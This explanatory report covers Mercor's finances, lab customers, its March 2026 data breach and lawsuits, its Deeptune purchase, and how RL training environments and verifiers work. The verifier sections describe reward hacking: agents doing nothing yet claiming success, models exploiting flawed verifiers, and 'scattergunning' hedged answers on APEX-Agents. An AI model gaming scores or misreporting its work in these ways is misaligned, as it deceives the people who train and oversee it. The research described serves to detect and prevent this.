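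Those other costs have grown. Mercor now has more than 400 full-time employees, by Sacra's count, and Foody wrote in November 2026 that the company spends three times as much on inference, the running of AI models, as on employee salaries. Mercor has not published either amount. If 400 people earned an average of $200,000, salaries would be $80 million a year and inference $240 million, for a total of $320 million, or about half of the gross profit at the June pace. At an average of $300,000, the total would be $480 million. These salaries are guesses, but inference is very likely Mercor's largest expense after experts' pay.

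The 33% gross margin seems to exclude most of this spending, since experts' pay accounts for nearly all of the direct costs. Foody describes inference as a tool that helps Mercor's own team work better, which would make it an overhead. But some of it may go towards customers' projects, for example when experts test draft tasks on AI models. If the whole $240 million were a direct cost, the gross margin at the June pace would be 21%. Anyone comparing Mercor's margin with a competitor's would need to know whether each company counts inference as a direct cost or an overhead.

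Sacra also says Mercor was reported to have positive free cash flow as of early 2026. Free cash flow is the cash a business's operations bring in, less what it spends on equipment and other long-lived assets. It can differ from profit, especially at a company that pays its workers every week. If customers took 60 days to pay, Mercor at its June pace would have had to pay experts about $220 million before customers paid for that work. Faster growth would increase that sum, unless customers paid sooner or in advance.

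Early 2026 was a favourable time to measure free cash flow, because Mercor's sales were probably growing slowly then and so tying up little extra cash. Monthly sales have since tripled, and no later figure is public.

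## Who pays Mercor, and did the March 2026 data breach drive customers away?

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from AI labs that make foundation models, which are large general-purpose models. Meta is the only customer known to have suspended its work with Mercor after the March data breach. As a group, the labs spent far more with Mercor in the three months after the breach than in the three months before.

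### The customers

The 91% comes from the documents The Information saw. It amounts to about $559 million of the half-year's $614 million, with the other $55 million coming from all other customers. Besides OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Mercor has named two newer labs to potential investors: Reflection AI, which develops open models, and Thinking Machines Lab. Mercor has not said how much each of them spends. A few labs already provided most of Mercor's revenue in late 2025, according to the TechCrunch article *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*.

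Foody gave Lazarus a broader list in July 2026, when he said that Mercor's customers included all of the "Mag Seven", a group of very large American technology companies, except Tesla. The other six are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Nvidia later invested in Mercor too. Several of the six train foundation models, so much of their spending with Mercor probably falls within the 91%.

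Mercor also sells to Chinese labs. They accounted for about 2% of its second-quarter revenue, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, which draws on Forbes' reporting from August. *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (Куликова, 2026), a Russian summary of a later Forbes article, reports that in December Foody put the share of Chinese customers below 1%. Both figures can be right because Mercor's revenue grew. Second-quarter revenue was probably around $400 million, which puts Chinese sales at $8 million, or a little under $3 million a month. By October Mercor was taking in $250 million a month, so the same Chinese sales would have been about 1% of the total.

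Mercor's sales to China are small, and it could lose many times as much if one large American lab objected and moved its projects elsewhere. Куликова reports that the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor for selling training data to China, and that Foody denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. According to The Information, Mercor's planned Asian office is meant to win customers that include Chinese model developers.

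### What losing one large customer would do

Each customer's share of Mercor's revenue is not public, so the table below is a hypothetical illustration of the effect of losing one. It starts from June's revenue run rate of $2 billion a year and the second-quarter gross margin of 33%, and assumes that Mercor spends $320 million a year on salaries and inference, the lower of the two rough estimates given earlier.

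| Lost customer's share of revenue | Revenue lost per year | Gross profit lost per year | Gross profit left after salaries and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | $0 | $0 | $340 million |
| 10% | $200 million | $66 million | $274 million |
| 25% | $500 million | $165 million | $175 million |
| 40% | $800 million | $264 million | $76 million |

Losing a customer that provides a quarter of revenue would roughly halve the figures in the last column. Mercor could offset part of the loss by running fewer AI models, because some of its inference spending presumably depends on how much work it has.

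Mercor has one advantage over a company with a large permanent workforce because it stops paying its experts when a project ends. Their pay is about two-thirds of the revenue Mercor loses, so the experts bear that part of the loss. In November 2025, Mercor told thousands of contractors that their work on a large project for Meta was over, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. Some said they were then offered similar work for less money.

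Growth could also make up for a lost customer fairly quickly. Mercor's run rate rose by $1 billion between June and October, or $250 million a month, so replacing a customer worth $500 million a year would take two months at that pace. But this estimate is optimistic, because most of the growth has presumably come from the labs. If a lab left, Mercor would also lose any future growth in that lab's orders, and if the lab left because it needed less expert data, other labs might soon cut their orders for the same reason.

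Labs have cut their spending on data labelling from time to time, according to an earlier article in The Information, which also reported that Scale AI had missed its revenue and profit targets for a year. Suppliers responded by looking for customers in new countries and offering consulting to large companies. Appen, an older Australian data-labelling company, turned increasingly to Chinese model builders. Mercor is now trying much the same things, but its main business is still growing.

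### The plan to depend less on the labs

Mercor wants to sell testing and training services to AI startups, including application developers that need to evaluate customised models, and to large companies outside the AI industry. According to 茄子, its fundraising materials list three customers: Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, the investment manager Blue Owl, and the bank Citi. What they buy from Mercor and how much they pay are not public.

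Mercor forecasts that by 2028 it will earn more revenue from startups and large companies combined than from the makers of foundation models. It expects those makers to account for less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

These are ambitious targets. If the labs' 91% share also applied in June, they were spending at a rate of about $1.82 billion a year and all other customers at $180 million. Even if the labs' spending never rose above that level, other customers would have to increase theirs tenfold to overtake them by 2028, and more than twentyfold, to over $3.6 billion a year, to push the labs' share below a third by 2030.

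Mercor has grown tenfold before, between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but that growth came largely from a few customers with very large training budgets. A bank that wants to test an AI agent on its own paperwork will probably order much less, and Mercor would need many such customers to match one lab.

The forecasts would also come true if the labs bought less. For example, if other customers tripled their spending to $540 million and the labs cut theirs to $500 million, Mercor would meet its 2028 target with revenue at about half its June 2026 level. The labs' share is therefore a poor measure of progress unless Mercor also reports how much the other customers spend.

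Foody described the new business in his announcement of the November funding round. A company takes an open model, which it can download and modify, and post-trains it, or trains it further, on the company's own kind of work. Mercor supplies the training data and the tests that show whether the model has improved. Foody wrote that "big tech, developers of open models, application layer companies, and the Fortune 500" were adopting what Mercor had built for the labs.

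The announcement gives no revenue shares and names no new customers. Two of Foody's four groups, big technology companies and developers of open models, overlap with the makers of foundation models. The announcement is good evidence of where Mercor wants to grow, but it does not show that the labs' share has fallen from 91%.

Selling to both AI labs and other companies may also be awkward. In 2025 Foody said labs needed Mercor because companies such as Goldman Sachs did not want to hand over data that would help models automate their business. The labs instead hired contractors who had worked at such companies and knew how they operated. Mercor is now trying to sell to the same kind of company, and Foody presents this as an advantage in his announcement: "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." A bank may want a firm promise that nothing Mercor learns from its workflows will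 reach a lab, and the labs may want similar promises about their training methods. Since the data breach, both have more reason to doubt such promises.

### The breach

In March 2026, attackers tampered with LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect their programs to AI models. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reports that they used a maintainer's credentials to publish two malicious versions of the library. The versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but they were designed to steal passwords and access keys from any system that installed them. Security specialists call this a supply chain attack because it reaches victims through software they trust. It affected many companies besides Mercor.

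Mercor told affected experts in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that the intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data from them. The company said it detected and blocked the activity "quickly", although the dates allow for up to a week of access.

The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and offered the data for sale on Telegram. Lazarus reports an estimate of four terabytes. According to a class action she cites, the data included passport scans, tax and bank details, interview recordings, facial biometrics and internal company records. Mercor has confirmed that personal data was stolen, but not the four-terabyte estimate or the full list.

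Mercor announced the results of its investigation on 25 June in *Update on Mercor security incident* (2026). It said the breach affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, no employee data was involved, and it had no evidence of fraudulent use. It offered those affected two years of free credit monitoring.

The first class action put the number of people affected at more than 40,000, which is under 1% of Mercor's network of five million. But by Sacra's count, Mercor has only ever hired about 100,000 people. If the breach mainly affected people who had done work for Mercor, 40,000 would be a large part of the workforce its revenue depends on. Mercor has not published its own number.

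The labs worried instead that competitors could use Mercor's projects to find out what a lab wants its next model to learn and how it plans to score the model's attempts. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) described these training methods as possibly the industry's most closely guarded secrets. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* says the data itself is also valuable because it can enable a model to work in entirely new fields.

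Mercor says the breach had a "very limited" effect on customers' information because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. This is plausible, since some of Mercor's experts do work in customers' tools, and material that never reached Mercor's systems could not have been stolen from them. Mercor says it shared specific findings with each customer, but it has not published them, so outsiders cannot tell which labs lost material or how sensitive it was.

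### Meta's pause and the other labs' reviews

Meta paused work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated the breach, as Wired first reported in early April. A Meta spokesman confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal, whose article the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpts. OpenAI investigated whether its training data had been exposed but continued its current projects, according to TechRepublic. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was also investigating, and Anthropic declined to comment to the Journal. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have published its findings.

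The pause was evidently still in effect in July. Dina wrote in a 10 July headline that the breach "cost it Meta", and 茄子 wrote on 22 July that the work had not resumed. Neither company is known to have announced a resumption since, so Meta's current status is unclear.

How much revenue Mercor lost is also unknown. The loss may have been smaller than Meta's size suggests, because the Meta project that employed thousands of contractors had ended in November 2025, more than four months before the breach. Meta was still a customer in March, but perhaps a smaller one than before.

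### The lawsuits

Contractors began suing within days. Lisa Gill, who lives in Hawaii, filed the first class action in federal court in Northern California on 1 April, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. She alleges that Mercor lacked basic security protections and seeks damages for everyone in the United States whose data was taken. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* describes another suit, which the law firm filed in the same court on 21 April. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports at least seven suits by 23 April.

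Beyond the theft, plaintiffs also allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and passed the data to clients, used recorded job interviews to train AI models, and trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. The last allegation could matter to the labs, which would not want a third party's documents in their training data. Mercor told the Journal that it "strongly" disputed the "speculative" claims and would present the facts in due course.

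These suits are separate from the 2025 case over whether experts are employees. They appear to be at an early stage, with no settlement or decision on the merits reported. Mercor may try to keep them out of court. ClaimsHero, which recruits claimants, says Mercor's agreement with workers requires them to settle disputes through arbitration, a private process before a neutral decision-maker. ClaimsHero and its partner law firms are therefore preparing a mass arbitration, in which many people bring individual claims at about the same time. This can be expensive for a company even before any claim is decided, since it often has to pay a fee for each case.

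Mercor could probably afford a settlement of ordinary size. Paying $500 to each of 40,000 people would cost $20 million, or about 11 days of gross profit at June's pace. Paying $5,000 each, which is conceivable if courts take the claims about facial scans seriously, would cost $200 million, or nearly four months of gross profit. Both payouts are invented for illustration. Losing a customer that brought in $165 million of gross profit every year would do more lasting damage than a single payment of $200 million.

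### Did every frontier lab expand its business?

Foody told Lazarus in July, "Every frontier lab has expanded their relationship with us since the data breach." "Frontier labs" usually means the companies that build the most capable models. Mercor had made nearly the same claim in its June update, that all frontier labs had increased their work with it "over the last few months".

The revenue figures support the claim for the labs as a group. The breach came at the end of March, so first-quarter sales came before it and second-quarter sales after it. Revenue was about $210 million in the first quarter and $404 million in the second, according to the more likely reconstruction of Mercor's monthly sales. The labs spent $559 million over the half-year. Even if all first-quarter revenue came from them, they would have spent $349 million in the second quarter, two-thirds more than in the first.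 If they accounted for 91% of revenue in both quarters, their spending nearly doubled.

The size of the increase depends on when growth picked up. If the run rate had already reached $1 billion in February, which is less likely, the same calculation gives an increase of at least a fifth. In either case, the labs as a group bought more from Mercor after the breach.

But a higher total does not show that every lab bought more. If Meta had provided 10% of Mercor's revenue in March and then stopped buying, the other customers would have had to increase their spending by 122%, instead of 100%, for the total to double by June. Mercor's published run rates would not reveal that difference, or the loss of a small lab.

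Meta's pause contradicts Foody's claim if Meta counts as a frontier lab, which it does by most definitions. Foody may have been using a narrower one that covers only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps a few others. Or some teams at Meta may have kept working with Mercor or quietly returned. This would fit Foody's statement in the same interview that every Mag Seven company except Tesla was a customer, but it conflicts with 茄子's report two weeks later, unless that report was repeating April's news. Foody may also have counted Meta as a customer because its contract was suspended rather than cancelled.

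The claim is best read as saying that Mercor's largest lab customers are spending more than before. Given the revenue, that is very likely true, but the claim is probably false if taken literally.

### Satisfied customers, or nowhere else to go?

Lazarus offered two readings of the labs' behaviour: they were remarkably loyal, or they had "nowhere else to go at this scale".

The second reading is partly persuasive. A large project can need thousands of professionals at short notice. A lab that dropped Mercor mid-project would have had to replace the lawyers and doctors, check the replacements' work and perhaps delay a training run. Many labs had also already stopped working with another large supplier, Scale AI, after Meta invested in it in 2025, because they did not want a competitor to own part of the company that handled their data.

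Meta's behaviour also fits this reading. Meta, the only lab known to have paused work with Mercor, had a large stake in a rival supplier. Its biggest known Mercor project had already ended, so a pause probably disrupted Meta less than it would have disrupted OpenAI or Anthropic. One case is weak evidence, though, and Meta may have had more data exposed or stricter security rules.

But the labs did have alternatives. Surge AI, a competitor, has more than a million labellers and experts and contracts with most of the leading labs, according to Contrary Research's profile of the company. Handshake AI and Micro1 sell similar services. A lab that already used several suppliers could have kept its current projects at Mercor and placed new ones elsewhere. The exodus from Scale shows that labs will leave a major supplier for a strong enough reason.

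The breach may not have been reason enough for customers to leave. Scale's problem was its ownership, which it could not easily change, while Mercor could replace its access keys and bring in outside investigators. A rival supplier that used LiteLLM could have been breached in the same way. If most of a lab's sensitive material was on the lab's own platform, the lab had little to gain from leaving Mercor.

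By October, about seven months after the breach, Mercor's monthly sales were 50% higher than in June. If the labs had stayed only because they could not move quickly, sales should have weakened as they found other suppliers. A lack of alternatives may explain why OpenAI did not stop its projects in April, but it explains the later increase much less well.

The increase doesn't prove that customers are satisfied either. ChinaTalk points out that demand for specialised data rises as labs raise more money and train larger models, so a supplier can get a smaller share of a customer's spending and still sell it more. For example, if a lab doubled its spending on expert data from $100 million to $200 million and cut Mercor's share from 60% to 40%, Mercor's sales to that lab would rise from $60 million to $80 million. Foody could then truthfully say that the lab had expanded its business with Mercor,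 even though most of the new money had gone to competitors.

How the labs divide their spending among suppliers is not public, so the size of any such shift is unknown. Mercor most likely grew because demand rose sharply and most labs decided the breach had not harmed them enough to justify moving. They were at least satisfied enough to give Mercor more work, some of which could have gone to Surge.

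## What does Deeptune build, and how do AI agents learn from it?

Deeptune builds working copies of office software such as Slack, Salesforce and spreadsheets, where AI agents practise tasks and get a score for each attempt. An agent tries the same task several times, and training makes the model more likely to act as it did in its highest-scoring attempts.

### Deeptune before the sale

Tim Lupo, Deeptune's chief executive, compares its products to flight simulators, because nobody would let a pilot fly a plane after only reading books and watching tutorials. Lazarus (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune’s $43M Series A*, describes simulated versions of the workplaces where accountants, customer support staff and the engineers who keep online services running work. In March 2026, Deeptune had about 20 people, all in New York, some of them from Anthropic and Scale AI.

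Mercor says Deeptune recreated "hundreds" of enterprise applications in two years. Neither company has published a list, and the number depends on what counts as an application. In March, Deeptune claimed hundreds of "training gyms", which could mean many simulated workplaces built from a few dozen programs. If 20 people built 200 applications in two years, they averaged five per person per year. That pace is easy to believe for simple copies, but harder to believe for faithful replicas of programs as large as Salesforce.

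Lupo also told Lazarus that Deeptune was the first company to build an environment, a little over a year earlier. This could be true only of companies selling environments to AI labs, because academic researchers had been training agents on simulated websites since 2017.

Deeptune's customers were Mercor and leading AI labs that it did not name. Mascorro and Casado (2026), whose firm Andreessen Horowitz had just led Deeptune's funding round, write in *Investing in Deeptune* that its environments were already producing gains on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer's desktop, and Terminal-Bench, a test of working through typed commands. Models had improved at such work. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% on OSWorld, just above the human baseline of 72.36%. But no public measurement separates Deeptune's contribution from the many other changes the labs had made to their models.

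### How a training environment works

Foody divides an environment into the software, the tasks and the verifiers. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, he adds the "world", meaning the emails, documents and records that fill the software.

Suppose a lab wants agents to keep customer records up to date. An invented task in a simulated sales system might run like this:

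1. The software starts in a fixed state. The system holds 500 customer records, including two with similar names, Northgate Dental and Northgate Dental Supplies. The inbox contains two emails from Northgate Dental about its new office, and the second corrects a mistake in the first.
2. The agent receives its task: "Northgate Dental has moved. Update its billing address and add a note saying where you found it."
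3. The agent sees a picture of the screen, or a text description of the page that lists its fields and buttons.
4. The agent acts by clicking and typing. In some environments it skips the screen and sends commands directly to the program. The software responds to each action, and the agent continues until it reports that it has finished.
5. The verifier checks the result and turns the checks into a score, here the share that the agent passed.
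6. The software returns to its starting state, ready for another attempt.

The table shows three attempts at this task. In one, the agent completes it correctly. In another, it finds the right address but also types it over the customer's shipping address, which should have stayed the same. In the last, it opens Northgate Dental Supplies by mistake and edits that record.

| Verifier's check | Everything correct | Shipping address overwritten | Wrong customer edited |
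|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate Dental's billing address matches the second email | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Its record has a note naming that email | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Nothing else in the system has changed | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The agent's closing message describes its changes accurately | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Score | 100% | 50% | 0% |

An ordinary program can make the first three checks by comparing the database with the expected result. The fourth involves judging a piece of writing, so the verifier would probably use a second AI model.

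### How the scores change the model

The aim of training is to make the model's expected score as high as possible. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, write the objective in this form:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

Here x is a task, y is an attempt at it, and R is the verifier's score. E means the average over all tasks and all attempts the model might make. θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts to raise J.

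A score means little on its own, because 50% could be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. A widely used method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) therefore compares several attempts at the same task. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, give the usual formula for an attempt's "advantage":

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the attempt's score, μ is the group's average score, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. In the Northgate example, the average is 50% and the standard deviation is about 41 percentage points. The correct attempt has an advantage of +1.22, the attempt that overwrote the shipping address has 0, and the attempt that edited the wrong customer has −1.22.

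Training then changes the parameters slightly to make the actions in the correct attempt more likely and those in the wrong-customer attempt less likely. The attempt with an average score has almost no effect. The score doesn't show which action made the difference, so training reinforces a pointless click in a good attempt as much as a useful one. Over thousands of tasks, however, training favors useful habits, such as checking for customers with similar names, because they turn up more often in above-average attempts, while pointless clicks turn up about equally in good and bad ones.

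If all the attempts get the same score, whether zero or perfect, the model learns nothing from that task because it has no better or worse attempts to compare.

### Why agents practise on copies

Training takes many thousands of attempts, and many of them fail. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model in a simulated computer-parts shop built by Surge AI, Mercor's competitor. In a single pass through 1,000 customer-support tasks, the model attempted each task 16 times, for a total of 16,000 attempts. Before training, it failed about three-quarters of similar tasks. Models working in the simulated shop made mistakes such as issuing wrong refunds and exposing customers' personal data, which would have harmed real customers in a live shop.

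Using a copy also makes it fair to compare attempts. Every attempt at a task in Corecraft had its own copy of the shop, with the same orders and stock. In a live system, a colleague might correct the customer's address between attempts, and the second would then score well or badly for reasons unrelated to the agent.

Using a copy also helps with verification, because whoever fills it with records knows which address is right. In a company's real database, someone would first have to find that out.

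The owners of live software may also refuse to let agents use it. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI. Other software companies work with the labs and know the quirks of their own products better than any outside builder. Salesforce, whose software Deeptune has copied, was among the investors in Mercor's November round.

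### What makes a copy costly or poor

SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on chips and AI, reports that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack at about $300,000. The difference in price comes mostly from how much of the original's behaviour the builder reproduces. A copied shopping site may need only a search box, some listings and a checkout, while a good copy of Slack needs permissions, threads and search that respond correctly to whatever the agent tries, including actions a sensible employee wouldn't take.

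The tasks can cost as much as the software. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 per task. At $1,000 each, 300 tasks would cost $300,000, as much as the expensive Slack copy. A lab can spread the software's cost by reusing it for many tasks and for later models.

Cheaply built copies often lack important behaviour. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that builders routinely use AI to produce buggy websites that are useless for training. A copy that works too neatly can also hide a model's weaknesses. The search tool in Corecraft returned at most ten results at a time and did not indicate when there were more. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was asked for all of November's orders for a product, it received exactly ten, the oldest from 18 November, and reported them as the full list. A copy that returned every order at once would have hidden this weakness, and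 training in it would not have taught the model to ask for the next page.

Copies also go out of date. If a software company moves a menu, agents trained on the old version may look for it in the wrong place. If a copy's records end in March but its clock shows December, an agent cannot sensibly answer a request for last month's orders. Agents also change, and start using tools the builder did not expect. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, went through 26,302 attempts at Mercor's own benchmark to see which software packages agents tried to use, and added every package that appeared at least 25 times. Until then, an agent could fail a banking task because its environment lacked a piece of software.

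Setting the right difficulty for a task is hard. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody described the ideal task as one that a model fails on a single attempt but gets right once or twice in 16 attempts. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept a success rate as low as 2% or 3%. At 2%, a group of 16 attempts has only a 28% chance of containing any success, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance. Very hard tasks therefore use a lot of computing power for each useful comparison. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A set of tasks that suits this year's model may therefore be too easy for the next one, even if the software still works well.

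### How a faulty verifier teaches the wrong behaviour

The Northgate verifier has a fault. An agent that changed nothing but claimed to have updated the address would score 25%, because it would pass the one check that nothing else in the system had changed. That is more than the agent that tried but edited the wrong customer's record scored.

Suppose the model makes four attempts, edits the wrong customer's record in three of them, and does nothing in the other. Doing nothing gets an advantage of +1.73, higher than the +1.22 for the fully correct attempt in the earlier example. This happens because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when the scores are close together. Training would push the model towards doing nothing and claiming success. Once someone notices the problem, it is easy to fix by counting the check for unwanted changes only if the billing address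 is right.

Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality of an environment.

Moya and colleagues built a small, extreme case in which a model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so the verifier accepted answers that copied it. They first trained the model on a mix of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and the rest answers that it rejected. They then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning. On test prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the trained model's answers, but only 2.2% of all its answers were correct.

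This happens because training raises the expected score, which is the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of a wrong answer that passes, and either one can grow. Which one does depends partly on the share of accepted answers that are wrong when training begins. In simpler simulations by Moya and colleagues, correctness improved when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%.

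Moya and colleagues used a hint that invited cheating and a model that was tiny by current standards, so the 2.2% shows how bad the result can get rather than what usually happens. Their mathematical result applies more widely. They prove that, in general, no one can tell from the training record alone whether accepted answers are wrong, because the verifier's scores look the same either way. Someone has to check accepted work by other means. When the researchers did this for a random quarter of accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, the model got 95.2% of test answers right.

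A verifier's average accuracy is also a poor predictor of how much it can harm training. Egashira and colleagues trained models on decimal arithmetic. With a sound verifier, the models improved from about 20% of answers correct to about 90%. The researchers then made the verifier accept any answer containing the word "python". The models learned to write what looked like Python code followed by an invented result, and their real accuracy fell to nearly zero. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the models opened their answers with it and still did mostly sound arithmetic, but their accuracy stopped improving too early. In another test, a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided verifier passed fewer wrong answers at the start.

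Rejecting correct work usually does less harm than accepting bad work. When the verifier rejected correct answers written in a certain format, the models learned to avoid the format and reached about the same accuracy later. But if a verifier rejects all correct work of a certain kind, the model cannot learn to do that kind of work. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) found both faults in a public collection of environments, including leaked answers that let agents pass without doing the work and incorrect reference answers that gave good work a zero.

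Some faults are easy to find before training starts. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an early environment for diagnosing failed training jobs. A simple keyword rule got a perfect score in it because information attached to the prompts gave away the answers. After this leak was fixed, the same rule scored 29.6%.

Other faults may appear only after a model has made many attempts. Foody says Mercor runs ten attempts at a task and has automated systems and people check whether the scores make sense. If a model finds a trick in 1% of its attempts, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in a run of ten, and training can then make the trick common.

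Some evidence suggests that reward hacking is rare in well-guarded training. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), on a model for office work, reports an audit of 4,352 attempts that confirmed four cases, all from one defective task. But a company that trained on that task without an audit would have reinforced the reward hacking.

### Does the practice carry over to other work?

A lab does not buy a simulated sales system to get a model that is good at one simulated sales system. The best evidence that the skills carry over comes from Corecraft. Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open Chinese model, on one pass through the 1,000 tasks. Its pass rate on tasks from the same shop that it had not seen rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. They then tested it on benchmarks that other groups had built:

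| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Parallel | Calling several software functions at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Serving customers of a different simulated shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

Toolathlon is the most interesting of these because many of its tasks, such as grading assignments or managing servers, have little to do with customer support. The share of Toolathlon tasks the model passed in all three runs nearly doubled, from 9.3% to 17.6%.

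Surge sells environments, so it had an interest in this result. Mehta and colleagues trained only one model and did not compare Corecraft with a cheaper or less realistic environment, so their explanation that realism and expert-written tasks made the difference is plausible but untested. The agent in Corecraft sent commands directly to the software instead of clicking through screens, so the study provides little evidence about the screen-based environments that are a large part of Deeptune's business.

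*SEAL* (2026) found less carry-over from ordinary reinforcement learning. Training on 400 examples of simulated tool use raised smaller models' average scores on unfamiliar tools by only about one percentage point. On τ²-Bench Retail, ordinary training raised one model's score by roughly three points, compared with 7.4 in Mehta and colleagues' Corecraft study. When the model also received cues about its typical mistakes during training, its score rose by nearly ten points. The two studies differ in model size, number of tasks and quality of material, so it is unclear which difference explains the gap.

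*AgentMercury* (2026), which has no connection with Mercor, used AI agents to create the business environments themselves. A model trained in them improved in seven of eight enterprise fields it had not practised in.

GLM 4.7, an open model, passed 26.6% of Mercor's corporate-law tasks after training on Mercor's material. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody said that it had passed only 4.7% beforehand and that the training took about $500,000 of computing power. He said the improvement carried over very well to GDPval, a test of work in many occupations, but gave no figure. The law result is a large gain from a small set of tasks, but it comes from Mercor, which wrote the tasks and the test and sells the data.

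Based on these studies, some of what agents learn probably carries over to other work, especially work with a similar structure, such as looking up records and applying a policy to them. None of the studies measures carry-over from a simulated workplace to a real company's systems, which is what the buyers ultimately want.

### APEX-Agents and its current scores

APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark, measures how well agents do banking, consulting and legal work in simulated offices. Professionals spent five to ten days building each "world" around an invented project, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*. The original worlds contained more than 160 files each on average. In one legal world, the agent has to search a company's messages and documents to work out an oil tanker operator's maximum liability. Mercor runs the tests on its own software, Archipelago.

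In September 2026 Mercor replaced the original 480 tasks with a revised set, version 1.1, partly because its verifier had a fault. In July, Bennett and colleagues had discovered what they call "scattergunning", in which models raised their scores by giving several answers to a question that had only one. The grading model checked whether the right information was present, so an answer that listed three possible valuations passed if one of them was correct. This happened even though the grading model had agreed closely with human experts in Mercor's original check. Bennett and colleagues do not say how the models came to do this, but training on rubrics of the same kind would reward it.

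Mercor's experts rechecked that each task had a single answer that the agent could find. A new grading model gives no credit for a criterion if the agent hedges, and the agents' instructions include a warning about this. Some older models lost more than 20% of their score under the new grading. The stricter grading also wrongly rejects 8.0% of correct items, up from 5.3% with a simpler grading model.

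Version 1.1 has 240 tasks in 31 worlds, according to Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*. The current leaders, from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, are:

| Model | Score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 84.2% | ±4.3 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | ±4.3 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 80.1% | ±4.7 points |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 78.0% | ±4.8 points |
| Hy4 | 77.6% | ±4.5 points |

These are probably the shares of tasks each model completed in full on a single attempt, since Mercor ranked models that way when it released version 1.1. The margins of error overlap, so the order of the top few models could easily be due to chance. The rise since September, when Claude Fable 5.1 led with 68.6%, is too large to be chance.

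A model can score well on single attempts and still be unreliable. In September, the most consistent model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which completed 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts. An employer would probably care more about that figure than the single-attempt score, because an agent that gets a valuation right one day and wrong the next still needs someone to check its work every day.

The best models now pass most APEX-Agents tasks, so by the 70% rule of thumb many of these tasks would be too easy to teach them much. Plenty of office work is still harder. Mercor and the legal software company Harvey offer Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks in which graders score finished memos and redlines. The top score on it is 27.4%.

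## Why did Mercor buy a startup its chief executive had backed?

Mercor bought Deeptune for its software, its staff and its business with the AI labs. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, had invested his own money in Deeptune with a purchase in mind, so he had a financial interest in both companies. His stake in Deeptune was probably small compared with his stake in Mercor, but neither company has disclosed the size of his Deeptune stake, what Mercor paid or how Mercor's board handled the conflict of interest.

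### From investment to purchase

Foody writes that he met Tim Lupo, Deeptune's founder, two years before the purchase and long before they talked about working together. Mercor later became a Deeptune customer, but neither company has said when.

On 19 March 2026 Deeptune announced a $43 million Series A, usually a startup's first large round of venture capital. Andreessen Horowitz led the round, with the firms 776, Abstract Ventures and Inspired Capital also investing. Lazarus also named three angel investors, who invest their own money: Foody, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, and Yash Patil, chief executive of the AI company Applied Compute.

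Mercor announced the purchase sixteen weeks later, on 9 July, without giving a price. SiliconANGLE reported that the deal had closed, but Foody wrote that day that Mercor "will acquire" Deeptune. Fenwick, the law firm that represented Deeptune, gives no closing date.

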